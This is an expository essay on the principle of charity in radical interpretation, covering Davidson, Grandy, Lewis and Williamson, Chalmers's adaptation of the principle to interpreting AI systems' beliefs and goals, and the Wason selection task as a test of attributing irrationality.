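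By 1974 Davidson was describing an interpreter who "optimizes" agreement and leaves room for errors she can explain. In 1984 he wrote that his point had always been that understanding depends on "the right sort of agreement". This rule is more sensible but vaguer. Wilson's rule gave a definite answer when four statements fitted Caesar and one fitted Prasutagus, but Davidson's interpreter has to judge which errors someone in the speaker's position would probably make, and two careful interpreters could judge differently.

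### Is charity optional?

Davidson told Lepore that the word "charity" was a misnomer, because the principle has nothing to do with being kind. He called it "the condition for understanding them at all". His argument runs as follows:

1. At the start, the interpreter knows only which sentences Kurt holds true and when, and this fits many combinations of meaning and belief.
2. She can't work out his beliefs first, because she can tell one detailed belief from another only by understanding his words.
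3. So she must assume something about his beliefs before she can interpret anything he says.
4. The only assumption available to her is that his beliefs are mostly true, as far as she can judge.
5. She can therefore understand Kurt only if she counts him right in most matters.

The argument convincingly shows that the interpreter must assume something, but it is less clear why she must assume that Kurt is right. She could also assign a meaning to "Es regnet" by assuming that he always mistakes rain for snow. The best reply is that there are countless ways of being wrong about the weather, and her records give her no reason to choose one over another. This makes assuming that Kurt is right the obvious starting point, but it does not show that most of his beliefs are true.

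Davidson thought it meaningless to suggest that charity could badly mislead the interpreter, since before she has matched the speaker's sentences with her own "there are no mistakes to make". That follows if charity is part of what determines meaning. But Kurt and his neighbours understood each other before the interpreter arrived. If their words already had definite meanings that did not depend on charity, her first guess could be wrong, and charity would be a method that might fail.

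By contrast, Davidson thought that speakers could in principle do without shared rules of language. In Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, Mrs Malaprop praises "a nice derangement of epitaphs", and the audience understands her to mean a nice arrangement of epithets. A dictionary would only mislead them. They work out what she means from the situation and from what a person in it would be likely to say. Davidson called convention a crutch, useful in everyday conversation but not essential. With neither convention nor charity, the audience would have no basis for interpreting her.

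Learning a first language also depends on shared responses. A child who hears "Regen" in several showers learns the word only if the next shower seems to her the same kind of thing. Davidson wrote that "before there can be language there must be shared modes of generalization". In the 1960s, the American philosopher Stanley Cavell had similarly argued that people can use a word in new situations because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what resembles what. These considerations make charity about rain and rabbits look unavoidable. They give less support to presuming that people are right about economics or the causes of disease, because nobody learns the words for those subjects by having someone point.

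### Different grounds for the two principles

Ludwig argues that the principles of coherence and correspondence need separate justifications. He supports coherence by reflecting on what it is to be an agent. The less coherent we imagine someone's beliefs, desires and actions to be, the less sure we are that we are imagining an agent at all. Agency doesn't disappear at an exact point, so the principle allows a good deal of irrationality, but only against a largely rational background. This argument seems right, and it doesn't depend on imagining an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of the speaker's language. Anything that speaks is an agent, so the principle applies to every speaker.

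Coherence also guarantees some true beliefs. Ludwig's example is that nobody has the concept of red without believing that red is a colour and that a surface can't be two colours at once. But these are necessary truths, which anyone could know without observing anything. A perfectly coherent thinker could still be wrong about whether it is raining.

An interpreter needs the principle of correspondence to succeed in radical interpretation, but this supports the principle only if we already know that she can succeed. Ludwig compares the problem to one that David Hume found with the assumption that nature follows general laws. We need that assumption to justify predictions based on the past, so we can't defend it by saying that such predictions are justified, which is what was in doubt. Davidson therefore has to show, without relying on any actual interpretations, that radical interpretation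 is possible for every speaker.

He tried to do this by arguing that language is public by its nature. People learn what words mean from what other people say and do, so the evidence for meaning must be open to all. In his words, "that meanings are decipherable is not a matter of luck". Ludwig replies that this guarantees much less than Davidson needs. A language is public if someone with similar concepts and similar, mostly true beliefs could understand its speakers. Davidson needs the claim that any possible speaker, in any circumstances, could understand them from public evidence.

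Creatures who sense magnetic fields and talk about little else could understand one another, so their language would be public, but a human interpreter who sees them turning this way and that in an empty meadow might never find out what they are talking about. Davidson would ask what reason we have for calling their noises a language. He similarly asked how we could know that someone from Saturn was translating a Plutonian language that we couldn't translate ourselves. That is a fair question about our evidence, but the creatures may be speaking whether or not we can tell, and Ludwig's objection requires only that possibility.

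Real interpreters have other resources. Ludwig points out that we know a good deal about our own psychology, and that the people we interpret have similar bodies and live in similar surroundings. So we can make reasonable guesses about what they notice and think. For an interpreter who meets Kurt in the street, this is a better reason to presume him right about the rain than any argument about the nature of language. Evidence can defeat this reason, for instance if she learns that he can't see or hear.

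### Are most of our beliefs true?

The interpreter judges Kurt's beliefs by her own. If most of hers are false, most of his may be false in the same way, and the two could still understand each other. Davidson nevertheless argued in 1983 that belief is "in its nature veridical", so that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false. Pritchard (2013), in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism*, examines how Davidson tried to reach this conclusion, which would rule out the sceptical possibility that we are brains in vats with mostly false beliefs. A brain in a vat has been removed from a person's body and connected to a computer that gives it experiences just like ours. If such a person's beliefs would be mostly false, we need some way to know that ours are not.

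Davidson first answered by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what would make Kurt assent to any sentence. This interpreter uses the same method as everyone else, so he finds that Kurt mostly agrees with him. Since the interpreter is never wrong, Kurt must be mostly right, and not just by the standards of people who might share his errors.

It isn't obvious why an omniscient interpreter would need charity. We use it because we don't know why speakers say what they do, but an omniscient interpreter knows exactly what causes every assent. Pritchard mentions a possible defence: if there are no facts about what Kurt believes apart from the best interpretation of him, even an omniscient being would have to interpret.

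Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in 1985 that the argument commits Davidson to the implausible conclusion that an omniscient interpreter actually exists. It might, because Kurt's beliefs could be mostly true in any situation that included an omniscient interpreter and mostly false in the actual one. Similarly, even if a firm's accounts would be in order if an honest auditor were checking them, they might not be in order when nobody is checking.

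Davidson could answer that an interpreter, unlike an auditor, need not change anything by being there. But then he must show that the beliefs a fully informed, charitable interpreter would assign to Kurt are the ones Kurt has anyway, and once he has shown that, the omniscient interpreter adds nothing to the argument. Brueckner returned to the argument in *The Omniscient Interpreter Rides Again* (1991), which Pritchard counts among the important critical discussions of it.

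In 1992 Ludwig reversed Davidson's omniscient interpreter argument by imagining an "omnignorant" interpreter, who is wrong about most things. If Kurt must largely agree with anyone who interprets him, he must largely agree with this interpreter too, and so most of his beliefs are false. To block this conclusion, Davidson would have to show that nobody could be so ignorant, which is what his argument was supposed to prove.

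Michael Williams added that the argument might succeed and still bring little comfort. If Kurt were a brain in a vat, an omniscient interpreter might take "Es regnet" to be about whatever state of the computer makes him say it. Kurt's belief would be true, but he would still be badly mistaken about his situation.

By 1999 Davidson regretted introducing the omniscient interpreter, and said that if his case could be made with one, it could be made better without one. His better argument starts from what gives thoughts their content. Suppose Kurt and a friend both react to the rain and notice each other's reactions. Many things lead up to Kurt's reaction, including the falling drops, the light they reflect and the activity in his nerves. The rain is where the causes of his reaction meet the causes of his friend's, so the rain is what they are both responding to. Davidson called this triangulation,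 and held that without it nobody could have a thought about anything.

If Davidson is right, our simplest beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them, so they can't all be false. On this view, we don't first form the concept of rain and then find out whether it applies to what is falling on us. Pritchard reads this as a transcendental argument, one that starts from something even a sceptic must accept. A sceptic who wonders whether all his beliefs are false is at least thinking, and on Davidson's account he couldn't think if his basic beliefs were mostly false.

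### Sosa's criticism

Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, takes up Barry Stroud's distinction between two claims. Davidson might mean that no one's beliefs could be mostly false, or only that no interpreter could correctly interpret someone and find most of his beliefs false. Sosa agrees with Stroud that the claim about interpreters doesn't imply the stronger claim about believers. The conditions of interpretation don't guarantee that the causes we assign to people's words are the real ones.

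Stroud thought that the weaker claim was enough to stop the sceptic. Nobody can sensibly say, "I believe that it is raining, and it isn't." Stroud argued that we similarly can't consistently believe both that we have the beliefs we do and that they are mostly false, so the sceptic has no possibility to challenge us with. Sosa disagrees. Something may be possible even if I can't sensibly assert it, and I can easily admit that it might not be raining although I believe it is.

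Sosa adds that what holds of each item on a list may not hold of the list as a whole. Suppose someone writes down 2, 5, 7, 3 and 8. None of these numbers could have been greater than 10, but the person could have written down a number greater than 10. Similarly, even if I couldn't coherently doubt any one of my beliefs, I could still suppose that I might have been mostly wrong. Sosa concludes that Davidson needs the stronger claim, and that only Davidson's account of how thoughts get their content could support it.

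Sosa then asks how much the stronger claim would establish. Suppose that demonic controllers took over Kurt's brain last night while he slept. He learned the word "Regen" from years of real showers, so it still means rain. This morning the controllers make him believe that it is raining, though he is lying in a laboratory. Triangulation explains how he can think about rain, but it doesn't guarantee that his beliefs about today's weather, or about anything else around him, are true. Davidson accepted that any particular belief about the world might be false.

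Sosa points out that if general reliability made each belief reasonable until something counted against it, this presumption would cover the astrologer's beliefs as well as the astronomer's. Only objections could then distinguish the two sets of beliefs, so a trusting person who knew of no objections to astrology would be justified in believing it.

He also questions whether people must meet things in order to think about them. Being disposed to say or think "Fire!" when there is a fire may be enough to have the concept of fire. We usually acquire such a disposition from actual fires, but someone could conceivably be born with it. Davidson could reply that humans don't acquire concepts that way, but his argument would then depend on facts about humans and not only on the nature of thought. Davidson conceded something close to this in his reply to the philosopher A. C. Genova, writing that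 his case seemed to rest partly on "a view of the way people are".

Davidson eventually gave up trying to refute the sceptic directly. He said he had set out to understand thought and interpretation, and if his account was correct, we have a basically sound view of the world and needn't also prove the sceptic wrong. He also dropped the idea that people must know his argument to be justified in trusting their senses, since then only philosophers who agreed with him would have any knowledge. Sosa notes that on this later view the reliability of their beliefs protects ordinary believers, whether or not they can explain it.

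Davidson's general claim that most of a speaker's beliefs are true is little help to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. It matters more whether Kurt, who says "Es regnet" ("It's raining"), has looked outside this morning and means what he says. He could be right about nearly everything and still say it on a dry day because he wants his sister to leave the bicycle. Davidson's argument is about what people hold true, and a liar says something he doesn't hold true. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady nevertheless later used the argument to defend our reliance on testimony.

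## Grandy: the man with the martini, and later versions of the principle

When Kurt heard a broken pipe in his cellar and said that it was raining, the sensible interpretation attributed a false belief to him. Richard Grandy made the general case for such interpretations in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). In his example, Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." A man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass, and he isn't a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden.

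Nobody at the party would take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden, because Paul has no idea that anyone is there. Yet an interpreter who tries to make Paul right as often as possible will choose that reading. It makes his belief true, whereas if he is talking about the man in front of him, he is wrong about both the drink and the profession.

Counting more of Paul's beliefs does not rule out the wrong interpretation. He presumably also thinks that the man he is talking about is standing by the piano and wearing a green tie, which is true only of the man in view. With enough beliefs like these, a count such as Wilson's would favour the right man. But an interpreter who cares only about truth can divide the beliefs between the two men, taking Paul to believe that the man in view is by the piano in a green tie and that the man in the garden is a philosopher. Wilson's rule would forbid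 this if Paul had used a name, because a name has one bearer throughout, but he used a description, and only once. The interpretation makes all these beliefs true, but it is absurd because nothing could have given Paul a belief about the man in the garden.

Grandy held that people form beliefs about physical objects through some causal contact with them, however indirect. Paul can see the man with the glass of water, and martini glasses usually contain martinis, so his mistake about the drink is easy to understand. He may have mistaken the man for a philosopher because the man looks like one he once met. Nothing similar would explain a belief about someone in the garden. Grandy concluded that it is better to attribute "an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth".

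Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, gives a version in which the cause of the mistake is plain. People call the man beside Paul "Ron" and describe him as a philatelist. Paul mishears both words and says, "John is a philosopher." A philosopher named John happens to be in the garden, but the mishearing fully explains Paul's remark.

Paul's remark could be about the man in the garden if Paul had some link to him. For example, if the host had told Paul at the door that a philosopher was outside with a martini, the interpreter would have to find out whether Paul was repeating what the host said or describing the man in front of him.

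The example is about whom Paul has in mind. His English sentence, taken strictly, may be true, since the only man with a martini is a philosopher, but we can still think that Paul believes something false about the man by the piano. This complication disappears in Siantonas's version, where both men have real martinis.

### The principle of humanity

Grandy thought that we translate people's words mainly to explain and predict what they do. A translation helps us work out someone's beliefs and desires, but to predict their actions from these we also need a model of how beliefs and desires lead to action. Grandy held that in practice we use ourselves as the model, rather than mathematical decision theory, in which people choose whatever best serves their desires given everything they believe. We consider what we would do if we had the relevant beliefs and desires.

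This works only if other people's minds operate roughly as ours do. Grandy therefore proposed the principle of humanity, which requires that the pattern of relations we take to hold among someone's beliefs, their desires and the world "be as similar to our own as possible".

Siantonas illustrates the point with a bridegroom. On one translation of his words, he wants to dance with his bride and thinks he will look clumsy. We can predict that he will dance anyway, because we know how much people expect a groom to dance at his wedding. On another translation, he wants to dance with an abacus and thinks that doing so will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. We have no idea what he will do next, or even whether he wants Leeds to win, so for Grandy such a translation is useless.

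The principle concerns how beliefs and desires are connected, so it leaves room for beliefs that the interpreter doesn't share, such as one that Charles got from a misprint in a schoolbook. It is often summarized as the rule that we should attribute "the propositional attitudes one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances", wording that Lander University's notes credit to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. This wording emphasizes how much the interpreter relies on imagining herself in the speaker's place. It also implies that if we would have jumped to a conclusion in those circumstances, even an unreasonable one, we should expect the speaker to have done the same.

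### Does the criticism apply to Quine and Davidson?

Grandy took Quine to be telling translators to maximise agreement about obvious truths, and thought this advice was right but not general enough. Obviousness comes in degrees and depends on a speaker's past and what he is paying attention to. The man by the piano can taste that he is drinking water, but Paul has only seen the glass.

Defenders of Davidson reply that this doesn't apply to his version of charity, which came to allow for errors the interpreter can explain. He also wrote that disagreement about how things are is more tolerable than disagreement about how they look. Paul could easily be wrong about what is in the glass, but it would be strange if he were wrong about how it looked to him. Gibson suggests that Davidson may have learned some of this from Grandy, and cites Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig's view that the two principles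 are closer than Davidson's critics supposed.

One difference remains. Davidson described interpretation as "epistemology seen in the mirror of meaning", so his interpreter looks at how evidence ought to support belief, while Grandy's looks at how people like us in fact form beliefs, sensibly or not. Gibson thinks Davidson's revised view more or less merges his two constraints, that speakers be consistent and that they be right about their surroundings, because both now depend on what a person has good reason to believe. Davidson's interpreter and Grandy's will agree about Paul, who has no evidence about the garden and wouldn't form beliefs about it without any.

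The reply concedes too much about Quine. His maxim warns translators against attributing startling falsehoods, and a guest's mistake about a stranger's job is not startling, so it gives no reason to take the guest to be referring to a philosopher in the garden. Siantonas also doubts that Quine wanted to maximise truth. Grandy's example is a good objection to anyone who does, and among the philosophers discussed so far, that best describes Wilson.

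### The interpreter as the measure of others

If we interpret people by imagining ourselves in their place, the result may depend on who does the imagining. An interpreter who never forgets a face may find it mysterious that Paul took a stranger for someone he had met, while an absent-minded one will find it natural.

The consequences are more serious when the speaker comes from another society. *Principle of charity or hybris?* (2008) argues that Davidson's charity becomes "a disguised form of conceptual imperialism" unless we revise its underlying idea of the human subject. The charge seems to apply more directly to Grandy, since he openly makes similarity to ourselves the standard.

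Part of the answer is that Grandy's standard applies to the connections between beliefs, not to the beliefs themselves. A Zande who blames a witch for his illness, consults the poison oracle and acts on its verdict has beliefs that most of Grandy's readers don't share, but they can follow how he moves from evidence to belief to action. The answer is weaker when the connections are unfamiliar. Suppose a woman stays at home because she dreamed of a flood. An interpreter who would never treat a dream as a warning will be inclined to look for another meaning in her words, even though the obvious reading is correct. The principle requires only as much similarity as possible, so plenty of evidence about how she treats her dreams can outweigh this bias, though it doesn't remove it.

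Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, proposed a "principle of explicability", under which translators should attribute beliefs and practices that they can explain. This keeps what was persuasive in the martini case without requiring the interpreter to draw the explanation from her own way of thinking. If she learns that the woman's neighbours all take dreams as warnings, and that parents teach this to their children, she has an explanation even if she cannot imagine doing the same. Henderson thought that in the early stages of research, translators following this principle would proceed in the same way as those following a properly formulated principle of charity.

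The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock raised another difficulty. We can't ask what we would believe in a speaker's position until we know what that position is, and it includes the other beliefs and desires we are trying to discover. Gibson answers that an interpreter can instead start with a complete interpretation, check whether the beliefs in it fit together and fit the speaker's surroundings in a familiar way, and compare it with a rival. An interpreter can see that Paul has just come in through the front door and that the garden is at the back without first knowing what he believes or wants.

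But Gibson finds a related problem for anyone who wants interpretation to explain what it is to have beliefs. To judge whether Paul's beliefs fit together as hers do, the interpreter must know what she believes, so the explanation already assumes beliefs. This problem matters less to Grandy, whose subject was translation.

### Lewis's constraints on interpreting Karl

Grandy compared speakers with ourselves, but he didn't specify which similarities matter most. The American philosopher David Lewis gave a fuller list. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his whole history and the state of every particle in him, but nothing about his mind. He wanted to know how far the physical facts settle what Karl believes, desires and means, and he proposed that a correct interpretation must meet six constraints as well as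 it can:

- Charity: Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to try to speak the truth in their language, and expect this of one another.
- Generativity: a finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive.
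- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis thought this put too much weight on language, and preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does and everything that has happened to him. Lewis gave Karl a word of Pig Latin, "Ionlay!", which means that a lion is present. If people climb the nearest tree whenever Karl shouts it, we can see that they want to avoid being eaten and think something dangerous is near. If there is usually a lion when he shouts, and if Karl and his friends try to tell one another the truth, we can work out what the word means.

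Lewis's charity leaves room for mistakes like Paul's. He wrote that we should even attribute to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. More exactly, a single way of reasoning from evidence should lead to roughly our beliefs given our experience, and to roughly Karl's given his. A single set of basic values should also produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly his when combined with his. Lewis answered the complaint that what Karl ought to believe is only our opinion by asking whether it would be better to go by an opinion we don't hold.

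His reply is convincing for beliefs, since an interpreter has to use some standard of evidence and can only use one she accepts, but it is less convincing for desires. In *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, Adrian Piper objects that people mostly desire different things, and that a theory which makes value depend on each person's desires has no room for the intrinsic values Lewis wants them to share. Lewis did say that the match need only be approximate, and that Karl's upbringing might have taught him to like raw eel. But nothing pushes Karl's tastes towards ours the way his surroundings push his beliefs about lions.

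Siantonas reads Lewis as holding that the correct interpretation makes a person as rational as possible. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, calls this a myth. He says Lewis thought words like "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from the everyday psychology that everyone uses to make sense of other people, which credits them with only "a modicum of rationality". The best interpretation of Karl is then the one that fits everyday psychology best overall, which allows for some ordinary foolishness. Elliott's reading agrees better with what Lewis wrote about attributing errors.

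Lewis came to think he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares him with a faulty pocket calculator. In a certain model, a particular hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of its effects on the rest of the machine. In one defective calculator, the state no longer has its usual effects. Lewis held that it still stores the number, because we interpret the model as a whole. Similarly, Karl might believe he is a fool even if this belief doesn't affect him as it affects other people, provided he is in the state that normally plays the role of that belief in human beings.

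If two very different interpretations of Karl met all six constraints perfectly, Quine would have said there was no further fact about which was correct. Lewis thought such a tie would show only that we had missed a constraint.

### Reasonableness, knowledge and good habits

More recent philosophers have tried to replace Lewis's list with a single thing to maximise. Robert Williams, whose 2020 theory starts from Lewis, holds that the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person's actions most reasonable given his experiences. Suppose Karl orders a coffee and drinks it. We could take him to want a mug of mud and to believe that he has been given one. These attitudes fit his behaviour and are consistent with each other. But the smell and taste of coffee give him no reason to believe that he is drinking mud, and it would be unreasonable to want to. Williams can therefore rule out this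 interpretation, which a demand for consistency alone would allow.

Colin McGinn had already given experience a central role in 1986, in an objection to Davidson. If a brain in a vat says there is something round and red in front of it, an interpreter who wants the statement to be true will take it to be about the machinery, as in Michael Williams's example. McGinn thought it much more plausible that the brain has a false belief about something round and red, because that is what its experience is like and people generally trust their experience.

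Timothy Williamson's view, published in 2007, is that the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which that person knows the most. Knowledge requires more than a true and reasonable belief. Siantonas gives the example of someone who sees rain on a screen and mistakes the screen for a window. The screen shows random weather, but it happens to be raining outside. The belief that it is raining is true, and a person who had never heard of the screen could reasonably hold it, but it isn't knowledge because that person could easily have been wrong.

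In an example of Williamson's, a man believes he can read people's characters in their faces. He looks at a stranger and forms many beliefs about what she is like. They are false of her but, by coincidence, true of another woman he has never met. If the best interpretation were the one that made the most beliefs true, his beliefs would be about the absent woman. But he wouldn't *know* anything about her, since he is only guessing, whereas he does know that the woman he calls "she" is standing in front of him. Interpreting him as talking about the stranger credits him with more knowledge, and it is plainly correct.

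Maximising knowledge can also leave ties. Siantonas discusses cases by M. G. F. Martin and Aidan McGlynn that seem to have this result, and says that Williamson refined his theory to deal with Martin's. The divided interpretation of Paul shows how a tie can arise. Paul doesn't know of either man that he is a philosopher, since the belief is false of one and accidentally true of the other. If the interpreter moves only this belief from the man in view to the man in the garden, Paul knows just as much as before.

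Siantonas, whose thesis Williams supervised, proposes that we look at people's dispositions to know, that is, at how well their habits of thought are suited to gaining knowledge. A passenger who consults the timetable boards at a station will generally learn more about the trains than one who listens in on the staff, even if the boards are sometimes wrong and the staff sometimes let slip something useful. So if we have to interpret a passenger as believing either the boards or what he overhears, the boards are the better choice. If the boards are wrong this morning and the staff are right, he would know more today by believing the staff, but he would have the worse habit.

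The same idea settles the tie about Paul. Forming beliefs about people one can see is a good way to gain knowledge, and forming beliefs about people one has never come across is not. Here is how the proposals divide over his belief that somebody is a philosopher:

| What the interpreter maximises | Whom the belief is about | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | the man in the garden | It is true only of him |
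| Similarity to ourselves | the man in view | In Paul's place, we would have no thoughts about the garden |
| Fit with everyday psychology | the man in view | People's beliefs normally come from their evidence |
| Reasonableness given experience | the man in view | Paul's experience includes nothing about the other man |
| Knowledge, by a simple count | undecided | Paul doesn't know that either man is a philosopher |
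| Dispositions to know | the man in view | Judging people one can see is the better habit |

Siantonas's theory also makes sense of the man in front of the screen. Looking out of a window is an excellent way to find out about the weather, so he followed a good habit that happened to fail him. But it is hard to say which habit a person is following. What the man did fits both the habit of looking out of windows, which usually leads to knowledge, and the habit of looking at this particular "window", which never does because it is a screen. Siantonas admits that the timetable example is only an illustration, and that it would be hard to fill in the details in a way that left an interpreter in real doubt. Normally the interpreter could see which way the passenger was facing.

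### Chalmers: working out what an AI system believes and wants

Lewis didn't intend anyone to carry out his task, since nobody will ever know every physical fact about Karl. But researchers can know almost everything about the computations in an artificial neural network, including the strengths of its connections and its activity at each moment, as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Chalmers therefore adapts Lewis's task to AI. The new task is to work out what a system believes and wants from the computational facts about it and the relevant facts about its environment. He prefers Lewis's version of radical interpretation to Davidson's because Davidson's limits the interpreter to behaviour, while Lewis's also allows facts about what happens inside the system.

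Some existing methods can identify which concepts are active in a network. Chalmers argues that this isn't enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know its attitude to what it represents. A system that believes a bank often refuses loans to members of some group is very different from one that has this as a goal. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers allows the relevant states to be much simpler than human beliefs and desires. He suggests that even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70.

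Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. Each entry could follow the form Lewis proposed for Karl, recording what the system believes or desires, how strongly, and when. In Chalmers's example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a confidence of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts that move as a goal and then makes it. The log could never be complete, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q", "p or r" and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only the active judgements, or the most important ones.

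To decide what an internal state represents, he draws on two ideas common in theories of mental content. One is information: a state may represent cats if it reliably occurs when there are cats. The other is use: it may represent cats if it makes the system talk about cats or look for them.

A 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, which Chalmers describes, combined the two. They trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained classifiers, known as probes, to read the state of the board from the network's activity. One probe detected whether there was a black tile on square e4. When the researchers changed the activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile better. This is good evidence that the pattern represents the tile, because the pattern both carries information about the board and guides play. But each probe detects only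 what it was trained to detect, so it won't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for.

Chalmers also discusses a method for editing what a language model seems to believe. After one such edit, a model completed sentences as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, and advised people to fly to Rome to see it. Yet when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it didn't supply "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome could have completed that sentence too. The model lacks some of the connections we expect of a person with the belief, as Kurt would if he had called rain a kind of furniture. Chalmers doubts that the method had found a robust representation of the fact.

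In the Othello experiment, the researchers applied a form of charity when they trained the probes on the actual positions of the tiles. The probes could succeed only if the network's representation of the board was mostly accurate. This is like assuming that Kurt is right about the rain, and the researchers' success in changing the network's moves is a reason to think the assumption was correct.

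An interpreter trying to identify a network's goals has no board to compare with its activity. Lewis would instead presume that Karl desires roughly what he ought to desire. But one of Chalmers's main reasons for interpreting AI systems is safety, which requires finding out whether their goals are dangerous. An interpreter who began by presuming that a system had good goals would be assuming the answer to that question.

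## Speakers who reason badly or hold delusions

Kurt in his cellar and Paul at the party made mistakes that anyone in their position might have made, so an interpreter can attribute those mistakes to them and still consider both men rational. Davidson's principle of coherence is the bolder claim that we can understand only speakers who are largely rational. To test it, we need speakers whose mistakes are harder to excuse. These include university students who fail a simple puzzle about four cards, and psychiatric patients who say, for example, that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife.

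### Wason's four cards

In the 1960s, the British psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle known as the selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, K, 3 and 7. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The experimenter then asks which cards you must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

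The answer is the D and the 7. Only a card with a D and a number other than 3 would break the rule, and either of these could be one. Nothing on the back of the 3 or the K could break it.

*Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem* (Wason and Shapiro, 1971) gives the combined results of four early experiments with 128 students. Five chose only the D and the 7, 59 chose the D and the 3, and 42 chose the D alone. Wason and Shapiro then tried a version about travel, in which the experimenter made a claim such as "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car". Ten of 16 students solved this version, compared with two of 16 who had letters and numbers.

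Other researchers had trouble repeating the result with journeys. Rules about what people are allowed to do have a more reliable effect. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The science magazine Nautilus reports that 75% of the students gave the right answer, which is to check the age of the person drinking beer and the drink of the person who is too young.

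*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments. The table shows how people divided among the four main selections, with Wason's D and 3 standing for the two parts of any rule. It leaves out everyone who chose another set of cards.

| Cards chosen | Abstract rules | Everyday rules | Rules about what people may or must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| D only | 36% | 23% | 13% |
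| D and 3 | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| D, 3 and 7 | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| D and 7 (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

### Bad reasoning, or a different question?

Wason thought people doing his card selection task look for cases that fit the rule and neglect the ones that could refute it. A less flattering explanation is that they just pick the cards the rule mentions.

A charitable interpreter will look for a reading of the question that makes the students' answers right, and there are good candidates. If a student takes the rule to mean that any visible D has a 3 behind it, she needs to turn only the D. If she also takes it to mean that any visible 3 has a D behind it, she needs to turn exactly the D and the 3. People often read conditionals both ways. In an example of Ludwig's, a card shark says that if a card has a certain mark on the back, it's an ace, and we take him to imply that all the aces have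 the mark. Together, these two readings would make three quarters of the choices in the "abstract" column correct.

An interpreter who wants to do more than make people right can test whether students really read the rule in these ways. In *Semantics as a Foundation for Psychology*, Stenning and van Lambalgen (2001) gave 81 students one of four wordings of a similar rule about vowels and even numbers. One wording said that if there was a vowel on the back of a card, there was an even number on the face. Under that wording, only the 7 needs turning, and the letter cards can't matter. Yet 15 of the 18 students given it turned a letter card, and their choices looked just like everyone else's. Students who were carefully following some unusual reading of the standard rule should have noticed when the experimenters spelled out a different reading.

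Many students also know what would break the rule. Wason and Shapiro had 12 of them first turn over 24 cards and say whether each one made the rule true or false. They almost never got this wrong, but only two of the 12 then solved the selection task. In one of Stenning and van Lambalgen's interviews, a student declined to turn a 5, explained that an E behind it would make the rule false, and still didn't want to turn it. It is hard to find a misreading of the rule that makes this refusal sensible.

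Other evidence favours the charitable side. Stenning and van Lambalgen found that students made the same choice for very different reasons. One student picked the A and the 7, the right cards in the standard task, but only because they had mixed up odd and even numbers. When the interviewer pointed this out, the student switched to the A and the 4.

They also describe an experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug with the rule that a hiker who stays overnight must bring fuel. People did fairly well at catching hikers who broke the rule, but much worse at finding out whether the rule existed. A hiker without fuel breaks the rule but doesn't make it false, so someone enforcing it can take it for granted and just look for offenders. The students in the imaginary bar also had this easier task, so their success doesn't show that they would reason better about Wason's question if only its subject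 were familiar.

Repeating the puzzle doesn't settle whether people reason badly or read the rule differently. Guy Gebauer and Donald Laming gave people the same cards six times. The participants mostly made the same choices, and Gebauer and Laming concluded that they were reasoning consistently from their own readings of the rule. Stenning and van Lambalgen reply that people who get no feedback may just want to look consistent. Test scores are more informative. In one group of American students, those who solved a version about destinations scored 83 points higher on a college admission test than those who didn't. The gap was 36 points for a version about a drinking-age rule. This suggests the usual answers to the harder destinations version are mistakes, although students who do well in tests may also be better at guessing what an examiner means.

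Ludwig points out that people understand their mistake once someone explains it. This is good evidence that they can follow the reasoning, but we also need to know what they say when they concede. Someone who says "Of course, there could be a D behind the 7" is admitting an oversight. Someone who says "Oh, I thought you only meant the sides I could see" is reporting a misunderstanding, so their first answer may have been reasonable. Some people don't concede at all. One of Stenning and van Lambalgen's students turned over the 7, found an A, and said that it didn't affect the rule.

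We can't settle the question with Quine's odds, because they depend on how often people who understand the puzzle still get it wrong, and we can't work that out until we know who understood it. Most likely, some wrong answers come from people who misunderstood the rule, and a good many come from people who understood it but failed to apply it.

### Cohen's defence and the case for weaker constraints

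The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show people to be irrational. *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994) summarises his argument that the principles of good reasoning and people's actual reasoning ability can't diverge, because the same intuitions determine both. We work out what counts as good reasoning by starting from ordinary judgements about particular inferences and adjusting our principles until they fit. Psychologists must start from the same judgements to describe people's underlying ability. Wrong answers must then come from something that interferes with that ability, much as a fluent speaker may stumble over a sentence when tired.

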